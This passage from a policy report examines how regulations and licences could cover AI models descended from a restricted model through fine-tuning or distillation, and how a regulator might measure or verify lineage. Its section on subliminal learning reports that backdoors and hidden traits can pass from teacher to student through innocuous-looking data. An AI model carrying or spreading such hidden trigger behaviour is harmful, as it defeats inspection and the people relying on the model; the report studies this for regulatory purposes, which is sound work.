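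The last condition was that the Act's duties applied only to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the compute for such models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the $5 million distillation figure among the criteria for a large developer, but a company that had spent $6 million on one student and nothing on other frontier models would have fallen well below the $100 million threshold. The distillation clause would have mattered mainly to companies that already trained frontier models and also sold smaller versions of them. Those companies are a sensible target for a safety law, but the clause would miss most of the developers that an origin rule needs to cover.

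The definition could also cover successive distillations. If C was a frontier model because of its descent from A, then E, which was distilled from C, would also have qualified if it cost enough and was smaller than C. D is harder to classify. Its developer did use A's output to train a model, and the definition had no exception for good faith, but it is doubtful that training on a public dataset amounts to "applying" distillation to A.

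The legislature then removed the clause in an amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment deleted both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition, leaving the threshold of 10^26 operations. Summaries written before the amendment passed can mislead. One in the National Law Review predicted that the law would cover distilled models.

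New York's stated reason for dropping the clause was consistency with California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version replaced much of the original text with language from California's law and adopted its definition of covered models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also describes the other changes as alignment with California, including lower penalties and a new test for large developers, which requires annual revenue above $500 million. This reason isn't evidence that anyone had found the clause unworkable, and New York dropped it before the law took effect.

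Under the amended Act, a frontier model is a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a foundation model as one with broad training data, general outputs and adaptability to many tasks. California's definition counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run, so A's operations may still count toward B's total. C, D and E now count as frontier models only if their own training exceeds 10^26 operations, which C's does not in this example.

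### The EU guidelines

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Many companies sell modified versions of models that others trained, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain when such a company becomes a provider itself.

The underlying test is whether the modification makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Regulators decide this case by case, but generally presume a significant change if the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the test itself, and says modifiers who exceed that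 figure have limited duties, mainly documenting what they changed. The figure is close to one reading of the Diffusion Rule, since a third of the original training compute is a quarter of the original and modification compute combined.

The threshold for B, a third of A's training compute, is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning on 20 million tokens uses a tiny fraction of that, so B's developer is not a new provider. The Commission doesn't treat developers who make small modifications as new providers because the original provider remains responsible for the model. Under an origin rule, however, a small modification to a restricted model is the clearest case for keeping the restriction, because the modified model is almost entirely the original. Copying the EU threshold into an origin rule as an exemption would free nearly every fine-tuned version of A from the restriction. The Diffusion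 Rule avoided this problem by applying its 25% allowance only to models whose parents were already unrestricted.

The threshold is no better as an upper limit, beyond which B would count as a new and unrestricted model. A developer with enough computing power could escape the restriction by training B further, even though B's most valuable abilities might still come from A. Compute measures how much work a developer did, but it is weak evidence of where a model's abilities came from. This problem is even greater for distillation.

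C's developer modified an unrelated base, so the EU test compares the new training with that base's compute, not A's. A third of the base's 6 × 10^24 operations is 2 × 10^24, or about 6.7 trillion tokens of training for a model of C's size. A developer that trained C from scratch would be the provider of a new model whether or not it used A's answers.

Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, among the activities whose computation counts towards a model's training total. This makes little difference to C. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so if A and C were the same size, counting the generation would add a third to the computation for the distillation stage. For 21.5 million tokens, that is about 2 × 10^18 extra operations. Training A took far more, 2 × 10^26 operations,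 but the recital does not mention a teacher's training. The Diffusion Rule's second technical note did count it, so a small student could be a controlled model under that note.

### Model licences

Developers of open-weight models have written some of the most detailed definitions of a descendant because they want their conditions of use to still apply after someone modifies the model.

OpenRAIL licences allow free use of a model but prohibit certain harmful uses. The version the BigScience research project wrote for its BLOOM model in 2022 defines derivatives to include modified models and any model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations or output "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". Its examples are distillation and training on synthetic data. The terms Google published for its Gemma models in 2024 have nearly the same definition,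 but add that the model's outputs are not derivatives in themselves. A user can therefore publish text generated by Gemma freely, but a model trained on that text to imitate Gemma is subject to Gemma's conditions.

If A had such a licence, B and C would both be derivatives, however little compute, data or money their developers used. D probably would not be, because its developer used text that A generated, but not in order to make D behave like A. The words "in order to" make purpose part of the definition, and a developer can hardly intend to imitate a model without knowing that it is using that model's outputs. The definition is therefore close to the knowing-distillation rule of the previous section, and it needs no numerical threshold. A regulator would still have to prove the developer's purpose. E's developer set out to imitate C, so E is covered if C's developer passed on A's conditions,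 as these licences require.

Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 prohibited using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives. In 2024, with Llama 3.1, Meta replaced this ban with a labelling requirement. Developers may distil Llama by training another model on its outputs, but if they distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama" so that its descent remains visible.

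DeepSeek went further. It released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that allows almost any use, and stated that users may distil R1 to train other models. DeepSeek did so itself by fine-tuning several Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. It noted that the Llama versions remain subject to Meta's licence, which shows that a distilled model can have obligations from both the weights it started from and the teacher it learned from. An origin rule needs to cover both, because C could have an unrestricted base and a restricted teacher, or the other way round.

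Unlike a public rule, a licence generally binds only those who accept it, and someone who finds A's answers in a public dataset may never have accepted one. The teacher's owner also cannot waive a public restriction by giving permission. If an agreement restricted R1, DeepSeek's consent to distillation would not make the students legal, but their developers would have less reason to hide where the students came from, so their origin would be easier to show.

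### Draft international agreements

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits further training of existing models. This limit applies to B and C alike, since both developers continue training an existing model, and it does not depend on A's role in either. A limit high enough to permit ordinary fine-tuning also permits ordinary distillation, which uses about the same number of operations per token. An agreement that relied on this limit would need a separate definition of descent to restrict either model because of its connection to A.

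The table compares the main texts. "Knowledge" refers to what a developer has to know or intend before its model counts as covered.

| Text | Trigger | Routes covered | Threshold | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (defunct) | Export or transfer of closed weights from the US or from controlled chips | Fine-tuning and quantisation; distillation from unpublished data | 10^26 operations; a closed teacher's training counts if over 10% of the student's training used such data | None |
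| RAISE Act as signed | A large developer's frontier model | Distillation into a smaller model with similar capabilities | $5 million compute cost for the student; $100 million total for the developer | None |
| RAISE Act as amended | Training a foundation model | Probably fine-tuning; not distillation as such | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the main duties | None |
| EU guidelines | Significant change to a general-purpose model | Modification of existing weights | Presumed above one-third of the original's training compute | None |
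| OpenRAIL (BLOOM) and Gemma terms | Use or distribution under the licence | Fine-tuning, distillation, synthetic data | None | Purpose of imitating the original |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Distribution of a model trained with Llama or its outputs | Fine-tuning, distillation, synthetic data | None | None, but binds only those who accept it |
| DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence | Distribution of copies | Permits all routes | None | None |

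## Measuring how much a descendant owes to the restricted model

A rule that exempts small contributions needs a way to measure them. A regulator could measure the computation a developer used to train the student on A's answers, the number of those answers, their share of the student's training data, or the ability the student gained from them. The same student can owe A almost nothing by one measure and a great deal by another.

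### Compute and share of training data

DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1 is a well-documented test case. One of the student models started from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Suppose this student takes one pass over 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 operations. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 series on 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), so training the base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The distillation adds about 0.02% to that total.

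DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), puts the real figures slightly higher, at 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, with two to three passes over them. That brings the addition to between 0.05% and 0.07%. A 25% test like the one in the Diffusion Rule would cover this student only after it had trained on 4.5 trillion tokens of R1's text, or 900 million answers.

Measuring by share of training data gives nearly the same result, because compute is proportional to tokens when the model's size is fixed. Four billion tokens out of 18 trillion is also 0.02%. The two measures differ only if a developer repeats data, since three passes over the same data triple the compute but add no new text. If only the distillation stage is counted, R1's share would be close to 100% even for a student that had seen only ten answers.

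It also matters whether the regulator counts the teacher's training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, set out the full cost of distillation. In simplified form it is

6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

where N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameters, D_S is the number of tokens in the distillation and D_T the number of tokens that trained the teacher. The terms stand for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues leave out the last term when the teacher already exists, which makes sense for a developer planning a budget. But if the teacher is model A, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, including that term raises A's share of the student's total from 0.02% to about 98%.

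The Apple experiments suggest that a teacher's compute is a poor measure of how much it transfers to a student. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and trained each student to match its teacher's full probabilities. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted ordinary text, so teachers that predicted equally well were equally useful, however efficiently they had been trained. Sometimes a better teacher produced a worse student, because the student could not match it closely enough. These were small models that learned from probabilities from the start, so the numbers don't apply to C, but a rule that adds up the teacher's operations should not treat more operations as more transfer.

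### The number of answers

Counting answers is simpler, and a regulator could count them from a dataset or account records. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed how few answers a developer may need. They collected 59,029 questions, had a Gemini reasoning model answer them, and selected 1,000 answers for quality, difficulty and variety. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those answers for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft treaty described earlier does not cover.

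On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high school students, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. Making it reason for longer before answering raised the score to 56.7%. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%. Even without the extra reasoning time, s1 therefore improved on the same Qwen model by about half as much as DeepSeek's student did, using roughly one eight-hundredth of the examples.

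The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 53.3% when trained on all 59,000 examples and 36.7% when trained on 1,000 random ones. With 1,000 chosen only for variety, it scored 26.7%, no better than before training. The test has only 30 problems, too few to settle differences of a few points, and the 95% interval for the gap between the full set and the selected 1,000 is −13 to +20 points. But other models show the same pattern. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B learned from different teachers, with 17,000 examples each, and scored 43.3% and 63.3%.

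A regulator would also have to decide which answers to count. The s1 team requested 59,000 answers and trained on 1,000, so a count from account records would be 59 times the count from the training file. Public allegations against Chinese developers tend to count exchanges, but that number alone doesn't measure how much a student model learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* discusses one such count, the 3.4 million exchanges alleged against Moonshot.

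A low threshold on share would not work either, because any threshold on tokens or share low enough to cover s1 would also cover the developer in the earlier web-text example. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, s1's training set holds 5 million tokens, or 0.00003% of what its base model had already been trained on. The web-text developer had never contacted A but accidentally trained on 20 million tokens of A's output.

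### What students gain and what they miss

In 2023 it was reasonable to think that distillation from text mostly copied style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the trained models did no better than the base models they started from, and some did worse. Their answers sounded confident and well organised but got facts wrong.

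Narrow imitation already worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of one factual quiz, and its score on that quiz quickly approached ChatGPT's.

Since then, base models have become much stronger, and teachers now write out their reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that s1's base had already learned to reason during pretraining and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. Their grader marked only 53.6% of the training answers correct, so the student can't have been relying on correct answers alone. Others doubt that activation is the whole explanation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 with its base and found reasoning patterns in the student that the base did not have.

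*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows the effect of written reasoning. It trained Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning traces from one of three commercial models, Gemini, Claude or GPT. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model scored 0.76%. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.43%, while training on traces raised it to between 52% and 55%. Some of the gain may be formatting, since a base score that low may partly mean that the model didn't answer in the expected form. The traces added much less on harder problems from the MATH benchmark, where the base model scored 1.01%, training on questions and answers gave 11.25%, and training on traces gave between 12.09% and 16.33%.

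Whether facts transfer as well as skills depends on the training method. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with 25 tables that convert pairs of digits into single digits, generated at random so that no model could guess them. The starting model learned 20 tables and how to apply them one after another. One teacher then learned the remaining five tables, and another learned to combine the original 20 in branching calculations. Averaged over four base models, students of the teacher that learned branching solved 79% of branching calculations with unfamiliar structures, compared with 0.7% for students of a control teacher that had nothing new to teach. Students of the teacher that learned the five new tables answered only 13% of questions about them correctly.

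In this method, the student writes the text and is corrected using the teacher's probabilities. The loss is the sum of q × log(q/p), where q is the student's probability for a token and p is the teacher's. An answer that the student almost never gives barely affects this sum, even if the teacher gives it a very high probability. When Tang and Yang switched to p × log(p/q), the divergence from the first section, the student learned much more factual knowledge. Ordinary distillation from text approximates this second version, so C's developer can probably transfer facts as well as skills, as long as A's answers contain them. A general reasoning test is therefore not enough for a regulator worried about pathogens, because a student may have learned specific facts that the test doesn't cover.

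A student's reasoning can also get worse while its accuracy improves. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a medical study, found that the error rate in steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis rose from 31.1% to 61.8% after distillation. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that students of R1 bore little resemblance to R1 in how much reasoning they used on different problems.

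### Subliminal learning

Even a careful inspection of the training data can miss part of what a student model learns. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter instructs a teacher model to prefer cats, has it continue sequences of numbers, fine-tunes a student on those sequences and then asks the student about animals. The student sometimes acquires the teacher's preference for cats, although the training data contains only numbers.

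The effect depends on teacher and student sharing a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Work it cites suggests this is because the instruction to love cats acts like a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activations, and fine-tuning gives the student a similar shift. The same shift would presumably mean something different in a model with different starting weights.

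Experimenters have transferred more than favourite animals this way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites the transfer of backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. The evidence that useful abilities transfer is weaker. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a teacher that scored 57% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, wrote number sequences and other unrelated text. Students trained on this material started at 24% to 26%, about what guessing would give, and improved by 2 to 6 points, or 4 to 11 questions. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, although all eight results were positive.

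Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect may not occur when a developer retrains a whole model.

C has an unrelated base, so subliminal learning probably doesn't affect it. But a developer could distil A into an earlier version of A or a model fine-tuned from it. A drafter who is concerned about hidden behaviour should not exempt such a student just because its training data looks harmless.

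### A threshold based on ability gained

The most direct measure of what a student owes to A is the gain in ability:

gain = student's score − score of the same base trained without A

Suppose a rule covers any student with an average gain of 10 points or more. DeepSeek ran almost exactly the comparison needed to apply it. It trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It then compared that model with the student it had trained on R1's answers.

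| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |

The average gain is 13.1 points, so the rule would cover the student. But the outcome depends heavily on the comparison model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the same student on three reasoning tests, where it averaged 91.4%. One version of its base trained by reinforcement learning alone averaged 85.1%, and another, with a better training recipe, averaged 93.6%. The student's gain is therefore either 6.3 or −2.2 points, and the rule would not cover it in either case. All the models scored above 84% on these easy tests, which left little room for a difference, but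 a developer contesting a ruling would choose tests like these. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that Mistral, the French developer, found a gain of only 1.8 points in its own comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model.

To apply the threshold to C, an examiner would need to know what its base was like before any teacher influenced it. This is difficult even for developers. DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning experiment on an older model, Qwen2-Math-7B, because Alibaba had released it before OpenAI's o1 appeared, so it could not have learned from the reasoning traces of models like o1. If C's base had already learned from some of A's answers, comparing C with its base would understate A's contribution.

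The examiner would also need to know what C's developer would have done without A. A developer with more chips, more data or a better training recipe would have built a stronger model on its own, so A would have added less. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student gets enough data or compute. If the examiner assumes that the developer would have had enough of either, A's estimated contribution falls to zero for any student.

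Training after distillation makes A's contribution harder to measure. A developer at the AI company Zyphra writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. If so, A's answers may have made the later improvements possible, or may only have saved some time. A chemistry study, *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), combined distillation with self-training and found that each stage's contribution depended on the student model, so an examiner can't assume that distillation always contributes the same share.

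The measurement also depends on the choice of test. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that a student can match its teacher's main score without retaining the teacher's other abilities. A test can also miss the teacher's contribution, which is just as awkward for a regulator. In *DistillGuard* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 fell from 68.4% to 67.8% after distillation from the larger Qwen3-14B, and its programming score fell from 94.5% to 91.5%. A regulator using an ability threshold would conclude that this student owed its teacher nothing, even though the teacher had written all the answers it trained on.

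Finally, someone has to train the comparison model. The whole fine-tuning run for s1 took only 7 H100 hours, but a large reinforcement learning run would take far more compute, and the examiner would need the developer's base model, prompts and training code. The developer would have a strong incentive to supply a recipe that makes the model without A look as good as possible.

### Several teachers

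Most students, including DeepSeek's, have more than one teacher. DeepSeek's students were trained on 800,000 examples, about 200,000 of which came from the data pipeline of V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. The category of general examples, which roughly matches that part, accounts for 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, so V3 looks less important when measured by tokens. The reasoning traces came from an intermediate checkpoint of R1 rather than the finished model. A rule that restricted only the finished R1 might therefore not cover its best-known students, unless it treated checkpoints as the same model, as the Diffusion Rule did.

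Different teachers also pass on different abilities, so a single score can't rank their contributions. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a reasoning model's student scored 75.1 on summarizing texts, compared with 71.0 for another teacher's student. That other student did better at sorting texts into categories, scoring 66.3, while its rivals' scores were lower but at least 55.3.

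A more basic problem is that the teachers' contributions can overlap. Suppose that C's base scores 30 points, and that it would score 50 after distillation from A, 48 after distillation from an unrestricted model G, and 52 after both. Adding A to the base raises the score by 20 points, but removing A when G is also present lowers it by only 4. Under a 10-point threshold, C is covered by the first calculation and exempt by the second. Averaging the two gives 12 points, which is a defensible compromise, but the examiner needs the scores of all four models to calculate it. With five teachers, the examiner would need 32 scores, one for each combination.

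A drafter could avoid this by asking only whether A was one of the teachers. This test would also stop a developer from diluting A's apparent contribution by adding other teachers with the same skills.

### Several generations

The calculation gets harder with each step. To find out how much E owes to A, an examiner would have to train a version of C without A's answers, distil E again from that version and compare the scores. Multiplying the shares is easier, but it assumes that C passes on what it learned from A at the same rate as everything else. If A accounts for 60% of C's gain and C for half of E's, multiplying attributes 30% of E's gain to A. In Tang and Yang's experiment, skills transferred well and facts hardly at all, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

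A model can show signs of descent even after the share of its ability that came from its ancestor is too small to measure. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve public models built on two of R1's students. Ten had been trained further without any new answers from R1, and the method still linked all twelve to R1. This shows that R1 is an ancestor, but not how much of their present ability comes from it.

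The same study shows how a badly chosen baseline can hide an ancestor. A different detection method worked well on mathematics questions when it compared the twelve models with their original bases. With the R1-distilled parents as the baseline, it recognised only 3 of the 12 on each of two question sets, because the comparison then picked up only the later training. A test of ability gained has the same weakness, because it would miss everything C learned from A if a developer could present C as the base of its next model.

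### Choosing a measure

The table applies the measures to the two 32-billion-parameter students, at 5,000 tokens per answer and one pass.

| Measure | Student of R1 | s1 | What an examiner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added to the base | 0.02% | 0.00003% | Training logs and the base's training compute |
| Number of answers | About 800,000 | 1,000, selected from 59,000 | The dataset, or account records |
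| Share of training data | 0.02% | 0.00003% | An inventory of all training data |
| Ability gained on AIME 2024 | 25.6 points over reinforcement learning alone | 23.3 points over the starting model | The base, the training recipe and the means to train a comparison model |

Compute and share are negligible for both students, and ability gained is too easy to dispute. For distillation, the better trigger is knowingly training on answers from A, as in the knowing-distillation rule and the OpenRAIL licences. A minimum number of answers could still exempt a developer who used a few dozen to check a data format. That minimum would have to be well below 1,000, and it should apply to all the answers the developer requested, including any it discarded.

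How much ability a descendant gained from the restricted model matters mainly if a regulator wants to keep out value created with controlled chips. That regulator would be relying on the hardest number to establish.

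## Requiring developers to declare what a model was built from

A rule against knowing distillation depends on what the developer did and knew, and the developer is the best source on both. A regulator can start by requiring a statement of lineage from anyone who wants to sell a model in a member state. Honest developers can mostly complete it from their own files. Because some developers may lie, the statement is credible only if inspectors can check it and false statements are penalized.

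### What a declaration should contain

The table shows what a truthful developer of C, the model trained on A's answers, would declare and which records would support each entry.

| Entry | Truthful entry for C | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version and a hash of the weight files | The weight files |
| Teachers | A, through a paid account; 12,000 answers requested, 10,750 kept | Prompts, raw answers and invoices |
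| Datasets | One reasoning dataset, written entirely by A | Training files and contracts with suppliers |
| Dates | Answers collected in March, training in April | Training logs and intermediate checkpoints |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so a hash identifies one exact file, whereas a name like "Qwen2.5" covers a series of models.

For each dataset, the form should let a developer distinguish "no model wrote this" from "we don't know who wrote this", because a blank could mean either. A dataset completed before anyone outside A's maker could query A is unlikely to contain A's answers, so proof of the completion date can quickly clear a developer.

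The records for a model like C take little storage. A distillation set of 21.5 million tokens, the size assumed earlier for the Shanghai project, takes up roughly 100 megabytes.

### The EU template

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Under "model dependencies", a provider that modified a model already on the EU market must name that model and link to its summary. A section on synthetic data covers data that the provider made, or had someone make, to train directly on another model's outputs, "in particular through model distillation". There, the provider must also name the generating models that are on the market and link to their summaries. If everyone complied,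 an official could follow the links from E to C.

The trail might end there, because A is not on the market. For generating models that are off the market, the template requires only "information", such as a general description of their training data, and does not expressly require a name. The field for modified models does not cover off-market models at all. Under an origin rule, the models that members keep out of their markets are the ones developers most need to name.

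The template has other gaps for this purpose:

- B's developer would probably file nothing, because ordinary fine-tuning uses too little compute to make it a provider under the Commission's guidelines.
- C's developer could buy a ready-made private dataset instead of commissioning one. A general description is then enough, unless the dataset is publicly known. The synthetic data section also exempts the use of models to "clean or enrich data", so a developer that had A rewrite existing solutions might argue that A had only cleaned them.
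- D's developer has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets of that type used in training. With 20 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off is 600 billion tokens. A published collection as large as DeepSeek's 800,000 distillation examples, at about 4 billion tokens, would need only a general description.

The template also doesn't require the proportions of the data mix, but a rule based on knowledge doesn't need them.

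### What developers disclose in practice

Before the Commission could penalise developers, few published summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries and one similar document, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, was made in good faith but still recorded the model's lineage poorly. It left out the field for models on the market used to generate training data and put their names in the next field. It also gave no details of the earlier model from which SmolLM3 was made.

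Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. It has given the summaries it graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It lists no summaries from Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. The lab's earlier review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), criticised vague wording, including on synthetic data, and noted that it was hard to tell which models some summaries covered.

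Developers can disclose much more. NVIDIA (2026) lists 153 datasets for its Nemotron 3 Super model and names the models used to generate nearly all the synthetic ones. One dataset is 40 billion tokens of competition mathematics generated by DeepSeek-R1, and another is a 4.6-billion-token mathematics set made partly with R1's 32-billion-parameter student. If an agreement restricted R1, a regulator could see from this list that Nemotron descends from it both directly, like C, and through a student, like E. But for four datasets from other companies, NVIDIA lists the models used as "Unknown".

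DeepSeek (2026) discloses far less in its technical documentation for V4. It states that its researchers construct question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically", but does not name any model used to produce them. The entry for model dependencies is "N/A", which would be accurate if DeepSeek trained V4 from scratch, even on the outputs of other models.

Most models come from much smaller developers, who upload them to Hugging Face's public website. The site has one field for the base model and another for datasets, but many uploaders leave the dataset field empty. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 152,246 models, nearly all with at least one like from a user. They could link only 26% to a training dataset, even counting datasets listed for a model's ancestors. When uploaders do name datasets, the names can be unusable.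 Jewitt and colleagues could match only 10,193 of 12,514 dataset names to a dataset on the site.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found that 39% of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads had a dataset listed. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong, though that figure doesn't separate omissions from false entries. Outsiders can recover some missing details from the configuration file that comes with a model, as *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) does, but a developer with something to hide can edit that file too.

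### What signatures and bills of materials prove

A digital signature makes a declaration harder to change or disown. C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media files come from, has been extended to AI models, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how. The publisher writes a manifest that lists the model's "ingredients", with a hash of each, and signs it with a private key. For a fine-tuned model, the ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and check the files by recomputing their hashes.

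A valid signature shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list of ingredients is complete or honestly labelled. C's developer could list its base and a file called "in-house reasoning data", leave A out, and sign the manifest, and it would still pass every check.

The signature would still help an inspector. If the manifest includes the dataset's hash, C's developer can't hand over a harmless substitute when the inspector asks to see the in-house data. It also can't claim that somebody else wrote the declaration, unless it can show that its key was stolen.

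In principle, A's answers could carry signed credentials naming A as the author. But for plain text, the manifest containing those credentials is a separate file, so anyone can copy the text without it.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, modelled on the lists that software companies keep. It makes declarations easier to search and compare, but it is only as informative as its entries. Erfan and colleagues generated bills automatically from Hugging Face pages and scored them for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100. Every bill had all the required fields, which cover little more than format and version numbers, but the part that includes datasets and limitations averaged only 20%.

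Records made during training offer stronger evidence. Erfan and colleagues describe several tools that make them, including AIBoMGen, which signs a list of datasets and software as a model trains, and AICert, which uses security hardware to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. If the hardware is sound, C's developer would find it much harder to leave a dataset off the list. The developer could still label A's answers as its own work, because the hardware doesn't record who wrote the files used in training.

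### Who has to prove descent

An agreement also has to assign the burden of proof, which decides the outcome when the evidence is incomplete. Either the authority must show that a model descends from A, or the developer must show that it doesn't.

Suppose the authority has the burden of proof, and C's developer declares only its base and some in-house reasoning data. If A's maker refuses to help, the authority has neither account records nor A's reasoning traces to test C against. Unless an employee talks or an invoice turns up, C stays on sale. But this rule spares innocent developers from having to prove anything.

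If the developer has the burden of proof, C's developer has to explain where its data came from. If it names an unrestricted model, G, as the source, an inspector can ask for the prompts and raw answers, run a sample of the prompts through G again, compare the new answers with the originals, and check the invoices. C's developer might have had G paraphrase A's answers, which would make the log of G's outputs genuine. But the prompts would then contain A's text, so the developer would have to forge them. The developer can still lie, but doing so takes more work and leaves more evidence for an inspector to find.

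The same burden could ruin D's developer if it is a company of three people that downloaded a public dataset whose page doesn't say where its text came from. The company can't show that A generated none of the text, and the dataset's publisher may not know whether A did. The company would have to withdraw D or retrain it on other data.

Large developers would also struggle. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that some web pages in the training data for V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that it had not included these intentionally. Whether or not that account is complete, any developer that trains on recent web text could make a similar statement, and none could prove that A's text is absent.

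Dividing the burden of proof would be better. A developer should have to prove which weights it started from, where it got each dataset and which models it queried. The authority should have to prove anything beyond that. If the developer can't produce the required records, or if a test of the model contradicts them, the authority could presume descent until the developer offers a better explanation.

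D's developer would meet its burden by providing the dataset's name, a hash, the download date and a saved copy of its page. The authority would then turn to the dataset's publisher. If it found that A had written part of the dataset, it could add the dataset to its public list, which would put later users on notice. C's developer would not meet its burden if it couldn't produce the prompts used to generate its "in-house" data.

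The presumption should apply only to models trained after the record-keeping duty begins. The EU similarly lets providers of models released before August 2025 leave gaps in their summaries if they explain why they can't reasonably fill them.

### Trade secrets and confidential inspection

Developers keep the details of their training data secret, and existing disclosure rules mostly allow this. The European Commission says its disclosure template requires less detail about licensed and private data to protect trade secrets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions in their first filings under a California transparency law.

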